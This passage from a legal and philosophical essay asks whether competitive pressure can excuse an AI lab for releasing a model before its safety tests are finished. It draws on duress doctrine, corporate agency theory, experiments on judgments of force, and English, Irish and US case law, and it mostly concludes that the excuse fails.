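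Timing matters too, though perhaps less than the law assumes. Katz finds it unclear why a threat must be imminent, since people can't always avert a distant one. Wright asks what difference immediacy should make if a threat is credible, hard to avoid and bound to be carried out eventually. But as Finkelstein points out, more time gives people more chance to avoid the threat. A lab that expects a disaster next year can publish its evidence, warn the government and ask a court to stop B, and it has a better case for being excused if nobody listens.

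A would also expose other people to a danger much like the one it fears. In *Abbott v The Queen*, a British case about a man who killed on the orders of a commune leader, the judges imagined a terrorist who threatens a man's family to make him plant a bomb in a crowded market. They asked whether there was any limit to the number of people he could kill to save his family. A would be asking the public to accept a risk of many deaths because it feared many deaths, which could make sense only if its release lowered the total risk.

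Finally, the Model Penal Code denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves in situations where duress was likely. Courts have mostly applied such rules to people who joined gangs. Founding an AI company isn't like joining a gang, and some founders say they entered the field to make it safer. But a founder who expected a dangerous race, joined it anyway and made no plan for resisting the pressure is in a poor position to claim that the pressure was irresistible.

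### Whether a company can be afraid

So far A has been treated as if it were a person. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, doubts that a corporation such as Amazon or Volkswagen can do wrong. If he is right, A doesn't need an excuse, and the people who decided to release the model must answer for the release themselves. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues instead that some well-organised groups are responsible for what they do, in addition to any responsibility their members bear. Even if List is right, such a group might be unable to feel fear.

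Rich (2018), in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?*, argues that a company can feel fear by way of its members. She imagines a three-member company that promotes only things it loves. It counts itself as loving a film actor if it is happy to see him, sad when he goes and wishes him well, and it settles whether it has each feeling by majority vote. A different pair of members has each feeling, so the company has all three and loves the actor, although none of its members does. Rich uses the example to argue that a group's emotion can consist of its members' feelings without matching any one member's.

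This works less well for an excuse. Duress excuses as an allowance for human frailty, and that reason is missing if a board can count as terrified when no director was. Rich mostly avoids this problem by excusing a company only when fear pervades it. She holds companies to a higher standard than people, partly because less frightened members can resist on the company's behalf, and partly because the state gives companies privileges and may expect more in return.

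Her main example is IG Farben, the German chemical company that used slave labour from concentration camps. Its directors told the court after the war that they had feared for themselves and their families. The court accepted this excuse for most of the charges, but not for the decision to build a factory next to Auschwitz to use the prisoners there. Rich also holds that only fear excuses, not calculation. She would reject the plea of someone who calmly concluded that his child's life was worth more than thousands of others. A board that votes for early release after comparing revenue forecasts has calculated in the same way, with much less at stake for itself.

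Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, make the best case that competition can excuse a company. They accept that competition is not duress, because duress is a response to a particular threat, while a market makes every firm's position generally insecure. They rely instead on Hobbes's state of nature, in which people have no common authority to protect them from one another. In their view, competition keeps firms in an artificial version of this condition, and a firm has an excuse for neglecting an obligation if meeting it would put the firm at a competitive disadvantage. They think most individuals within firms cannot use this excuse, and that firms can use it only if we accept a strong view of corporate personhood.

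Rich finds it easier to excuse the people than the company, while Silver and Garofalo find the reverse. Both may be right, because the Nazis threatened directors and their families, whereas competition threatens the firm.

However, an excuse that rests on a firm's vital interests should require more than a competitive disadvantage. If Lab A has enough cash for two years, six months of testing would put it at a disadvantage without endangering its survival. Even a person whose life is at stake may not do just anything to other people to save it, so it is hard to see why a company could. Hobbes's idea also fits some rivals better than others. As Silver and Garofalo explain, two parties are in a state of nature only relative to each other, when no authority governs both. Two American labs have a government that could order them both to finish their tests, but an American lab and a Chinese one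 have no common authority, and neither do their governments. Hobbes himself used nations as an example.

### Being pressed and choosing the lesser evil

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Allied Irish Bank lent heavily to property developers. Silver and Garofalo quote its former chairman, Dermot Gleeson, who told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that refusing new loans would have damaged the bank, and that competitors would have met its customers' demands within a week "with glee". He was claiming both that the bank was under pressure and that refusing would have been futile. He did not suggest in that passage that the country was better off borrowing from his bank than from its competitors.

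AI companies often make that further claim, as Anthropic did when it argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a claim to have chosen the lesser evil, which German law covers separately in section 34 of the criminal code. Unlike section 35, it covers danger to property and any other legal interest, so a lab could count its lost revenue. But the interest the lab protects must outweigh the one it harms, and the act must be "an adequate means for preventing the damage". Lab A would have to compare what would happen if it released the model now with what would happen if it waited six months. Showing that its board was under enormous pressure would not help it meet either requirement.

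Choosing the lesser evil must also have been the reason for the act. Finkelstein argues that people can't justify what they did by circumstances they knew nothing about, even if it happened to turn out well. By the same logic, if A released its model to meet a sales target, it can't adopt the safety argument afterwards. If A acted for the sake of safety but misjudged the risks, it would need an excuse rather than a justification. According to Finkelstein, a person who made such a mistake could rely on section 35 of the German code only if they had been trying to prevent something as serious as death or grave injury.

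Gardner helps explain why executives would rather argue that they chose the lesser evil than plead weakness. He thinks self-respecting people want to show that they acted rightly or, failing that, that they met the standards of their role. They are most reluctant to say that they could not control themselves. That plea would be especially damaging for a company that asks the public to trust it with dangerous technology, because if no board could have withstood the competition, that is a good reason not to leave the decision to boards.

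Fear is an even weaker excuse for government officials. Finkelstein suggests that private citizens may put their own families first, but that officials may have to consider only the general welfare. A minister who approves a dangerous system because a rival state is ahead therefore can't use her fear as an excuse, and would have to show that approving the system was the lesser evil.

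## Experiments and surveys on what people call forced

In several experiments, people seem to have judged an act before deciding whether it was forced, and they were less willing to call it forced if they thought it was wrong. A lab that says its rivals forced it to release a model early invites the public to reason in the opposite order, deciding first whether the lab was forced and then how much to blame it.

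Calling an act forced affects how people treat the person who did it. Martin and Cushman (2016) note that people condemn coerced agents less for the outcomes they cause. In their experiments, someone who chose to do the right thing and accidentally caused harm received more punishment than someone who was forced to do the same thing. So even a lab that meant well can gain by saying it had no choice.

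### The captain and the doctor

Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, based an experiment on Aristotle's captain. They gave each of 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, one of two short stories. In both, a storm is about to sink a small ship, and the captain can save it only by making it lighter. In one story he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he throws his wife overboard. Participants rated how much they agreed that he "was forced" to do it, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

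A second experiment, with 56 people, used stories about a doctor whose hospital requires doctors to obey the chief of surgery. The chief orders the doctor to give a patient a drug. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and knows the drug will cure her. In the other, the doctor likes her and knows it will kill her. The doctor obeys both times. A third experiment gave the same stories to 60 people but asked whether the doctor really had the option of refusing.

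| Statement | Average agreement when the act was acceptable | Average agreement when the act was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced to throw the cargo (or his wife) overboard | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| The doctor was forced to prescribe the drug | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The doctor did not really have the option of not prescribing it | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Phillips and Knobe explain these differences by what people think of the option the person turned down. Letting a ship sink to save some cargo seems too foolish to consider, so people don't see it as a real option and conclude that the captain had to throw the cargo overboard. Refusing to drown one's wife seems right, so people think the captain could have refused, even though the ship might have sunk.

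This would also explain a 1983 finding by Reeder and Spores. In their experiment, a man in a pizza parlour either gives money to a charity box or steals from it, because his date asks him to. People gave him little credit for donating but readily blamed him for stealing. They might likewise give a lab little credit for finishing tests that a regulator demanded, but readily blame it for skipping tests because of a competitor.

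However, the paired stories may differ in more than morality. Some readers may have thought that the captain could lighten the ship about as much by jumping overboard himself as by throwing his wife, although the story ruled this out. A rule about obeying the chief of surgery presumably doesn't cover orders to kill, so a doctor who refuses a lethal order has less to fear from the hospital. Participants who reasoned like this had noticed a real difference in the pressure.

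Even the captain who threw away cargo scored only 4.6, not far above the midpoint, which Phillips and Knobe labelled "in between". If people only lean towards calling the textbook case forced, they may not agree that a company is forced to act when it fears losing six months of sales.

In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe repeated the captain experiment with 400 people online. They added an imaginary conversation in which Sam says the captain could have decided not to throw the cargo (or his wife) overboard, and Alex replies that this isn't a relevant possibility. Participants rated how much they agreed with Alex. These ratings helped to account statistically for morality's effect on judgments of force, though the researchers concede that the data also fit other explanations.

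A follow-up gave better evidence by using only the cargo story, in which the captain did nothing wrong. Some participants wrote a paragraph about what else he could have done, while others summarised the story. Those who wrote about alternatives judged him less forced. Drawing attention to other options can therefore make an act seem freer even when people don't disapprove of it. A company that talks only about its rivals' launch dates will probably seem more forced than one whose critics have just listed ways it could have waited.

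### Who the question is about

In a scenario from Young and Phillips (2011), *The paradox of moral focus*, a captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. The researchers recruited 120 people online, excluded 11 of them, and asked some whether the sailor was forced to do it and others whether the captain forced him. When passengers went overboard, people agreed more strongly that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced. There was no such gap for cargo.

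The gap is odd, because if the captain forced the sailor, then the sailor was forced. Young and Phillips think people adjust their answers to suit whichever person they are blaming. They found the same pattern with the doctor and the chief of surgery, and with a story based on real war crimes. In the war crimes story, agreement that a commander forced his soldiers to torture prisoners averaged 5.54, compared with 4.53 for the statement that the soldiers were forced.

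In another experiment, all 56 participants were asked whether the captain forced the sailor to throw the passengers overboard. Ratings averaged 5.11 among those who read a version of the story centred on the captain and 3.96 among those who read a version centred on the sailor. Young and Phillips say the facts were identical. But the version centred on the sailor also dwelt on his own danger of drowning, which may have led readers to think he would have thrown the passengers overboard without an order.

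"Paradox" may be too strong for these results. In the main experiments, different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. When 83 people in a pilot study answered both, 43 gave the same rating each time, 29 rated the captain's forcing higher, and 11 did the reverse. Seeing the questions together may have helped some of them be consistent.

Newspaper readers usually see only one story at a time. They could think a funder forced Lab A to release its model if the article is about the funder's ultimatum, but that the lab released it freely if the article is about the harm the model did.

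### Orders and storms

Most of the reasons for excusing duress apply whether the danger comes from a person or from nature. Young and Phillips tested whether ordinary judgments of force follow the same pattern by asking a new group whether the storm had forced the crew to act. The answers averaged 5.39 when cargo went overboard and 2.83 when passengers did. They then compared ratings of how much the storm forced the sailor with the earlier ratings for the captain. People thought the storm and the captain forced the sailor about equally when the sailor threw cargo overboard, but that the captain forced him much more when the sailor threw passengers overboard.

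So the source of the pressure mattered a great deal for a terrible act but hardly at all for an acceptable one. However, the captain still gave his order in the stories about the storm, and Young and Phillips suggest that having a person to blame may have made participants attribute less force to the storm. The comparison therefore doesn't show how people would judge a storm and a human threat if each acted alone.

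The intentions of whoever applies the pressure also seem to matter. In Phillips and Shaw, *Manipulating morality*, people blamed a wrongdoer less if a third party had created the pressure intending the wrong to happen, but only if the wrongdoer did precisely what the third party intended. By that standard, Lab A would be blamed somewhat less if it released its model early to satisfy the funder, who wanted an early release. It would not be blamed less if it did so in response to the saboteur or the careful rival, since neither wanted that.

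How much people think someone was forced may also depend on what the person applying the pressure knows. People thought the chief of surgery had forced the doctor less when the chief did not know that the drug would kill the patient, even though the order was the same. Similarly, people might say that a funder who knows A's tests are unfinished forces A more than one who does not, even though A stands to lose the same payment.

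Like a storm, a market can produce results that nobody intends, but study participants might blame "greedy investors" in a way they would never blame the weather. The storm results are therefore a poor guide to how people judge competitive pressure.

### Economists and the minimum wage

In October 2006, the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, published a statement signed by 659 economists in favour of raising the federal minimum wage. Daniel Klein, an economist who opposes the minimum wage, sent the signatories a questionnaire. Klein and Dompe (2007), in *Reasons for Supporting the Minimum Wage*, reported the answers of the 95 who took part. More than half said that the minimum wage law was not coercive in any significant sense.

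Klein found this denial hard to accept, because the law threatens force against employers who pay less. He argued in *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (Cato Unbound) that everyone would call it coercion if a neighbour imposed a minimum wage on them. He concluded that economists' views on policy are closely linked to how they use the word "coercion". He had "no doubt" that most opponents of the minimum wage would call it an incursion on liberty, but his questionnaire went only to supporters. Richard Epstein, another critic of the law, also found the denial puzzling in *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (Cato Unbound, 2007), but two critics are too few to show what opponents in general think.

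Only about 14% of the signatories replied, and the views of the other 564 are unknown. A majority of the 95 respondents could be as few as 48 people, or about 7% of those who signed. The questionnaire was not anonymous, and Klein told recipients that he opposed the policy they had just endorsed. Economists who wanted to argue with him may have been more likely to answer.

The questionnaire's wording is a bigger problem. Vanderslice reproduces it in *Letters from the Editor*. It defined liberty as freedom from political or legal restrictions on one's property or freedom of association. Respondents who wanted to say that the law was not coercive had to tick an option that also committed them to giving "little to no weight" to this definition. Their answers may therefore reflect their views of the definition more than their views of the law. Vanderslice, who had signed the statement, ticked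 "other" and wrote that telling the poorest workers to "root hog or die" may itself involve a degree of coercion unworthy of a rich democracy.

Sanchez (2007), in *Define Coercion… Or Else!*, suggests other explanations that don't involve approval of the law. The economists may have thought the minimum too low to change most people's wages, or they may have reserved "coercion", as Hayek sometimes did, for unpredictable demands by particular people rather than stable general rules. But according to Econlib (2010), Peter Dorman, an economist on the same side of the debate who had signed many petitions for more regulation, admitted that enforcing a minimum wage involves coercion.

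The survey is therefore weak evidence that people withhold the word "coercive" from policies they like. A better survey would also question opponents of the law and ask both groups whether very low wages are coercive. The philosopher Liam Murphy expects the two groups to disagree. In Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept*, he argues that people's use of the word follows political divisions so closely that there is no right answer about whether the minimum wage is coercive. He thinks this hardly matters, because the real dispute is about what rights people have and what governments should do.

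### What labs may mean by it

Suppose two people read the same forecast of how a six-month delay would affect Lab A. One thinks the world needs A's model soon, and the other thinks releasing it untested is reckless. If the experiments carry over to companies, the first person will be more willing to say that A was forced. Saying "We were forced" would then partly express the view that racing is acceptable, so it could not be an independent reason for that view.

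The speaker may be sincere. Executives who believe in their company's mission may find a long delay so plainly wrong that they no longer consider it an option. Moral judgment may also influence their critics. When David Sacks says that AI companies can simply agree not to build superintelligence, he may be describing their options accurately, or he may find their complaint unconvincing because he disapproves of it.

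Moral judgment may also explain why A seems more forced by a reckless rival than by a careful one. Researchers could test whether moral judgment has this kind of effect by keeping the rival and the lost sales the same and varying only what A's skipped tests might have revealed. In one version the model might give poor tax advice, and in another it might help people make biological weapons. If participants thought A stood to lose the same amount in both versions but was less forced in the second, the size of the loss could not explain the difference.

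A lab could reply that a bias in people's judgments doesn't settle what coercion is. If being forced means having no acceptable alternative, as Olsaretti holds, then whether A is forced depends on its cash, its debts and what would happen to its staff, and A may be right about these even if its directors are biased. This is a good reply, but A has to produce its accounts to support it.

Young and Phillips regard the effect as a bias, which they call motivated reasoning. Knobe argues instead, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to make sense of the world. On that view, participants who denied that the captain had to drown his wife may have been using "forced" correctly. Wertheimer's moralized theory would support them, since the captain was not entitled to save himself that way. But this reading is no better for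 the labs, because A would again have to defend the release before calling it forced.

The experiments also raise a difficulty for philosophers, who test theories of coercion against examples such as Nozick's slave-owner and Feinberg's millionaire. Murphy notes that any analysis of a concept depends first on people's intuitions about such cases. If those intuitions change with the character an example focuses on, a theory that fits them may seem right partly because of how its author described the case. One precaution is to ask of the same case both whether the funder forced Lab A and whether Lab A was forced, and to distrust any theory that depends on different answers.

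## English criminal cases on duress of circumstances

In the 1980s, several driving cases led English judges to recognise duress of circumstances, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to escape death or serious injury, even if nobody ordered the offence. It is the closest English criminal law comes to duress without a coercer, so it looks promising for a lab that claims competitive pressure coerced it even though its rivals demanded nothing.

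However, duress of circumstances is a defence to a criminal charge, and in many places a company commits no crime by releasing a poorly tested model. If the release is lawful, the cases are useful only as a guide to moral judgment. To see how they would apply, suppose Parliament has made it an offence to release a powerful model without six months of safety tests, and Lab A has broken this law.

### From a pavement to a hijacking

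In *R v Willer* (1986), a driver drove onto a pavement to escape a gang of youths who were threatening to kill him and his passenger. Prosecutors charged him with reckless driving, and he pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled out a defence of necessity. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because it thought a jury should have considered duress. This stretched the usual meaning of duress, because the gang had not told Willer to drive on the pavement.

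In *R v Conway* (1988), two men ran towards Conway's car. His passenger, who had narrowly escaped a shooting some weeks earlier, shouted at him to drive off, and he did so recklessly. The men turned out to be plain-clothes police officers. The Court of Appeal quashed this conviction too. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), the court held that reckless drivers have a defence if circumstances constrained them to drive as they did to avoid death or serious injury to themselves or someone else, and that it does not matter whether this is called duress or necessity. Since the men were police officers, the case also shows that the danger need not be real, as long as the defendant reasonably believes in it.

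*R v Martin* (1988) concerned a disqualified driver who took his son to work. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission describes the case in legal submissions from 2026. Martin said that his wife, who had mental health problems, had threatened to kill herself if the boy lost his job. The Court of Appeal found this hard to believe. The boy's brother was at home, had a licence and could have driven him, and Martin had told the police nothing about any threat when they stopped him. But the court held that a jury should have decided whether to believe him, by asking two questions:

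1. Did the defendant act, or might he have acted, because he reasonably believed in a situation that gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury?
2. If so, might a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, have responded to that situation as he did?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the jury must acquit. The son's job is the most important detail for Lab A. Losing it would have been an economic loss, and the court took that loss seriously only because Martin said a death would follow.

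The next case, *R v Pommell* (1995), extended the defence beyond driving. Police found Pommell in bed with a loaded submachine gun. He said he had taken it during the night from someone who was going to shoot people with it, and that he had meant to hand it in the next morning. The trial judge thought he had waited too long. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and said that duress of circumstances could be a defence to any crime except murder, attempted murder and some forms of treason. It also said that a person in Pommell's position must stop committing the offence as soon as he reasonably can.

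The defendants in *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998) were Iraqis living in Sudan who feared that the Sudanese authorities would deport them to Iraq. As the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission recounts, they made a plan on 8 August 1996 and 19 days later hijacked a plane, which landed in England. The trial judge kept the defence from the jury because he thought the danger was not close enough to provoke a spontaneous reaction. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, holding that the danger must be imminent but need not be immediate. It observed that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, nobody would have expected her to wait for the Gestapo to knock on the door.

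### Dangers from people and from nature

Willer, Conway and the hijackers all feared other people, but English judges have generally held that a danger from nature would equally support the defence. In *R v Howe* (1987), Lord Hailsham accepted that duress arises from human threats and necessity from other dangers, but called this "a distinction without a relevant difference". He could not see how a person of ordinary fortitude could be excused under one kind of pressure but not the other.

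Lord Hailsham used this equivalence to narrow the defence. In 1884, judges had convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy. He thought someone who kills because of a threat should have no better defence than they had. His argument supports treating a storm and a gunman alike, but it gives no reason to extend the defence to new kinds of pressure.

Lord Bingham discussed the same distinction in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. *Duress of circumstances?* (2005), a New Zealand blog post published the next day, summarises his view that duress is akin to necessity, which applies when the danger comes from outside circumstances rather than human threats. Hasan claimed that a violent drug dealer had ordered him to burgle a house, so the court did not need Lord Bingham's remarks about other dangers to decide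 the case.

According to the blog post, New Zealand may not need a separate defence of duress of circumstances, since one plea covers threats and the other covers everything else. But it isn't obvious which plea would cover Willer, because people created his danger but nobody demanded that he commit the offence in exchange for his safety. Lab A's case raises the same problem, because its reckless rival, B, is a human source of danger but has not threatened A. English judges have seldom had to say which plea covers such cases, since they apply nearly the same test to both. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Lord Woolf thought that courts had been right to blur the distinction between duress of circumstances and necessity.

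The US Model Penal Code treats threats from people separately from natural dangers. Its section on duress requires that somebody coerced the defendant by using or threatening "unlawful force" against a person. Someone who breaks the law to escape a storm must therefore rely on the Code's section about choosing the lesser evil.

The two tests can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a driver's brakes fail, and he saves himself by swerving into a cyclist, who suffers much the same injuries the driver would have. He has no defence under the Code, because the two evils are equal and he has not chosen the lesser one. An English jury could still excuse him if it thought a sober person of reasonable firmness might have swerved too.

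In other respects the Code is more generous than English law. Duress can be a defence to murder, and the threat need not be of death or serious injury if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted it. But Lab A could not plead duress under the Code either, because competitors and customers use no force. In England, the absence of threats from its rivals would not by itself defeat the defence.

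### Which losses count

Lab A would have difficulty relying on duress of circumstances in England because of the kind of harm it fears. Every case the Crown Prosecution Service cites in favour of the defence involved a threat of death or serious bodily harm. In *R v Baker and Wilkins* (1997), two people damaged a door while trying to get a child back from her father. The Court of Appeal refused to extend the defence to fear of serious psychological injury.

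In October 2010, police broke into a cannabis factory in east London and found about £42,000 worth of the drug and three Vietnamese people, who said that someone had hired them to clean and then locked them in. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Dao & Ors v R* (2012), their barrister argued that a threat of false imprisonment should be enough for duress, and that the proper line was between threats to people and threats to property.

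The evidence against the defendants was overwhelming. The unit contained food, mobile phones, a small shrine and a key to the door. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a threat of imprisonment alone is enough for duress, but they said provisionally that they would be "strongly disinclined" to accept one without a threat of death or serious injury. They treated it as settled that a threat to property is not enough.

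Some of the reasons for this strictness apply only to courts. Prosecutors have to disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt, often with no witness except the defendant. Judges also fear encouraging gangs to threaten the people they recruit. In a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted, Lord Simon warned against "inscribing a charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers". Someone who is only judging how much to blame a person locked in a warehouse need not share these worries, and might reasonably be more lenient than the court. But being locked in a warehouse is much worse than losing customers, so Lab A has a much weaker case for leniency.

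The Court of Appeal considered financial pressure in *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985). The defendant, who had smuggled cocaine, said that criminals had threatened to kill or injure him and his family. He was also deeply in debt, and the criminals had threatened to reveal that he was homosexual. The court held that only the threats of death or injury could support duress, but that the trial judge was wrong to suggest they had to be his sole reason for acting. The defendant could rely on them as long as he would not have smuggled the drugs without them.

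This is more lenient than Colburn's test for non-voluntary choice, which requires a sole reason. If A's directors truly feared for their lives, they would not lose their defence because they also wanted the revenue. Without that fear, wanting the revenue would not give them a defence.

In *Quayle & Ors v R* (2005), the Court of Appeal dealt with several defendants, including a business owner, who had grown, imported or supplied cannabis to relieve pain. Barry Quayle had lost both legs below the knee and usually rated his pain at eight out of ten. His trial judge ruled that avoiding pain, however severe, was not the same as avoiding serious injury.

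Anthony Taylor ran a clinic in London that supplied cannabis to about 700 patients, many of whom had AIDS or multiple sclerosis. Customs officers caught him with 20.5 kilograms of cannabis from Switzerland. He called the clinic a charity at one point and a business at another, and some patients paid enough to cover staff salaries. He said he had acted out of concern for patients who would otherwise suffer. His trial judge was willing to assume that pain could count as serious injury, but still kept the defence from the jury. The judge thought Taylor was not responsible for the patients in the necessary way, and that the evidence showed a choice rather than any "forcing" of his will. The Court of Appeal dismissed both men's appeals.

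A lab that says the world needs its model makes a plea much like Taylor's, but with weaker evidence. Taylor could name his patients and proposed to call four or five of them as witnesses to explain what would have happened to them without the drug.

Lab A's plea about the careful rival fails because losing business is not death or serious injury. A might try to argue, as Martin did, that somebody would die if it lost business, such as an employee's child who depends on the company's health insurance. But it would have to convince the jury that it had released the model for the child's sake, and the jurors would surely wonder why it hadn't paid for the child's treatment instead. The pressure might still reduce A's fine. Lord Bingham observed in Hasan that judges can adjust a sentence to reflect how much a defendant is to blame, even if duress fails as a defence.

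### Threats that name no crime

*R v Cole* (1994) is the closest parallel to ordinary business pressure. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Cole robbed several building societies to repay a loan shark who had threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid the money. The Court of Appeal refused him a defence of duress because the lender had demanded repayment but never told him to commit a crime.

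The gang in *Willer* had not told anyone to commit a crime either, but driving away took Willer straight out of danger. Robbing a building society could protect Cole only after he handed the money to the lender, and he might have found money or protection in other ways. The court also rejected duress of circumstances because it thought the link between the danger and the robberies was not direct enough.

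Cole had no defence even though he faced violence, and the link between the pressure and the act is even less direct for Lab A. An early release attracts customers, whose payments help the company satisfy its creditors. The creditors have not told Lab A to skip its tests, and none of them is going to physically harm a director.

Cole's lender made the kind of threat that duress requires but did not order him to commit a crime. The funder goes further by insisting on release by a set date. If it knows that A cannot finish the tests by then, it is asking A to break the law, which supplies the connection that Cole could not show. But the funder threatens only to withhold money, which is not the kind of threat that duress requires.

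The saboteur's threat is unlawful, but if the attack would damage only the data centre, the threat is to property and does not count. If the attack would kill people working there at night, the harm qualifies, but B did not order A to release the model, so A would have to plead duress of circumstances and explain how the release protected its staff. Perhaps B would have no reason to attack once the model was public, but A could have protected its staff more simply by sending them home.

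### Protesters and lawful alternatives

A lab that acts out of fear of a lethal rival system has a more serious plea, because it claims to be preventing deaths. Protesters often make the same claim, and their cases are the best evidence of how judges treat it.

On the evening of 28 March 2017, fifteen people cut through a fence at Stansted Airport and surrounded a plane that the Home Office had chartered to take about 60 people to West Africa. Some locked themselves together around its nose wheel. The protesters believed that passengers would face violence, trafficking or death. In *R v Thacker and others* (2021), the Court of Appeal described most of their evidence about these risks as vague and general. One protester knew of three people at risk, but the group did not know whether a last-minute legal challenge had changed anyone's position. They had also planned the action for months and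 practised putting up scaffolding poles in a field in Oxford.

The trial judge did not let the jury consider necessity, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. It followed *R v Jones* (2006), in which the House of Lords judged the conduct of protesters at military bases in the context of a functioning state, where people can take legal disputes to the courts and political ones to the voters. The protesters in this case still won their appeal, because the court decided that their conduct was not dangerous enough for the offence charged. It could have reached that result without discussing necessity.

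The hijackers in *Abdul-Hussain*, whose plane also landed at Stansted, could not count on Sudanese courts to stop their deportation, but the people on the Home Office flight could turn to British courts. Five of those passengers later established a right to remain in the UK, which supports the court's view that lawful remedies existed. The protesters could reply that the five had time to use those remedies only because the plane never left.

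Irish judges considered similar arguments in *DPP v Dowling*. In April 2017, Dan Dowling and a co-defendant entered a restricted area at Shannon Airport and marked a US military aircraft with a warning not to fly. The co-defendant said they wanted to prevent deaths in the Middle East. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage but convicted them of trespass. According to Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal*, the appeal judges upheld Dowling's conviction and said that, as a matter of principle, nobody can rely on "direct action protest" as part of a defence of necessity.

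The Irish Supreme Court overturned that decision in November 2026. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the court held a person can't be guilty of trespassing with intent to commit criminal damage if they had a lawful excuse for the damage. The trial judge had not explained this to the jury. Dowling's solicitors, in Irish Legal News' *Mulholland Law welcomes Supreme Court judgment in Dan Dowling case*, add that the court ordered no retrial and said an honest wish to protect people is not enough unless the conduct is also objectively reasonable. Because the decisive error concerned lawful excuse, Dowling's victory does not by itself show that protesters can plead necessity.

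The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had intervened in the case to argue for a broader defence and pointed to more sympathetic decisions abroad. In Washington State, Ward broke into a pipeline facility and closed a valve to stop the flow of oil from tar sands. An appeal court ruled in 2019 that he should have been allowed to argue necessity to the jury. Two years later, in another climate protest case, the state's Supreme Court said that a lawful alternative must be effective to count as reasonable. A defendant who has repeatedly tried an alternative without success can therefore ask a jury to decide whether it was reasonable.

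These rulings allowed the protesters to argue the defence before a jury but did not acquit them. In *R v Breen* (2024), two people who had blocked roads to stop logging raised the defence in a Canadian court. The judge accepted that climate change was an existential threat but rejected the defence because the danger was not imminent enough and they had lawful alternatives.

### Fear of a rival's system

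Suppose company A releases its model because it fears that the reckless rival's system will help someone start an epidemic, and prosecutors charge the company. A would pass the first part of the *Martin* test if it acted from a reasonable fear that people would die.

It would not matter much that A's directors had learned about the danger second-hand. In *R v Brandford & Ors* (2016), the Court of Appeal heard the case of a woman who had carried drugs because her boyfriend told her that violent men were threatening him. The trial judge ruled that she could rely only on threats she had experienced herself. The prosecution did not defend that ruling on appeal, and argued instead that she had faced no immediate danger.

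A would then have to show that a sober person of reasonable firmness might have responded by releasing an untested model. Its plea would probably fail here, because releasing the model would not stop B's system, whereas Ward closed a valve to stop the oil he thought was dangerous, and the Stansted protesters stopped the flight. Even if A had warned the government many times without success, that would not show that releasing the model would work.

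The defence would also fail if the danger was not imminent, if A had a reasonable way to escape it or had voluntarily exposed itself to such pressure, if a person of ordinary firmness would have resisted, or if the charge was murder.

The best precedent for treating competitive pressure as coercion may be Pommell, in which the defendant said he had taken a gun from a more dangerous man to keep him from having it. AI companies make a similar claim when they say that careful developers should stay at the frontier because reckless ones will. But a lab that builds a dangerous model does not take one away from anyone else, as Pommell did when he took the gun. Pommell also had to give up the gun as soon as he reasonably could, whereas a lab that wants to stay in the lead usually plans to build another model.

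A might argue that releasing the model was the lesser evil, rather than claim an excuse. The leading English authority for this argument is *Re A* (2000), which concerned conjoined twins. Both would die unless surgeons separated them, but the operation would kill the weaker twin. The Court of Appeal allowed the operation. The three judges gave different reasons, and Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. As the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission explains, he did not think the surgeons' will had to be overborne. He required that the operation be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that the surgeons do no more than was reasonably necessary, and that the harm they caused not be disproportionate to the harm they avoided.

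In *Re A*, the surgeons could show that both twins would die without the operation and that one would probably live with it. A lab would need comparable evidence that people would die without its model and that an early release would save them. The hospital also asked a court for permission before the surgeons operated. A lab that believed an early release would save lives could likewise ask the government for an exemption first.

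## Contract cases on lawful commercial pressure

In England, a court can set aside a contract made under a threat of financial ruin, though such a threat is no defence to a crime. Judges began to accept this ground, called economic duress, in the 1970s. They have since had to decide when hard bargaining becomes coercion, even where one party threatened only to do something lawful.

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). It confirmed that a company pleading economic duress must prove that the other party put illegitimate pressure on it, that this pressure caused it to agree, and that it had no reasonable alternative. In the High Court's *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH* (2026), the judge explained that causation depends on what actually led the company to agree, while whether it had a reasonable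 alternative depends on what a reasonable person would have seen. A company that proves all three can cancel the agreement, but it loses that right if it carries on with it after the pressure has ended.

### "Commercial pressure, but no coercion"

In the Privy Council case *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), the Pao family agreed to sell a company that owned an unfinished 21-storey building in Hong Kong. The buyer was Fu Chip, an investment company that the Lau brothers controlled and had just listed on the stock exchange. Fu Chip was to pay in its own shares, valued at HK$2.50 each. To avoid depressing the share price, the Paos promised to keep 60% of the shares for about a year, and Lau Yiu Long promised to buy those shares at HK$2.50 each at the end of that period.

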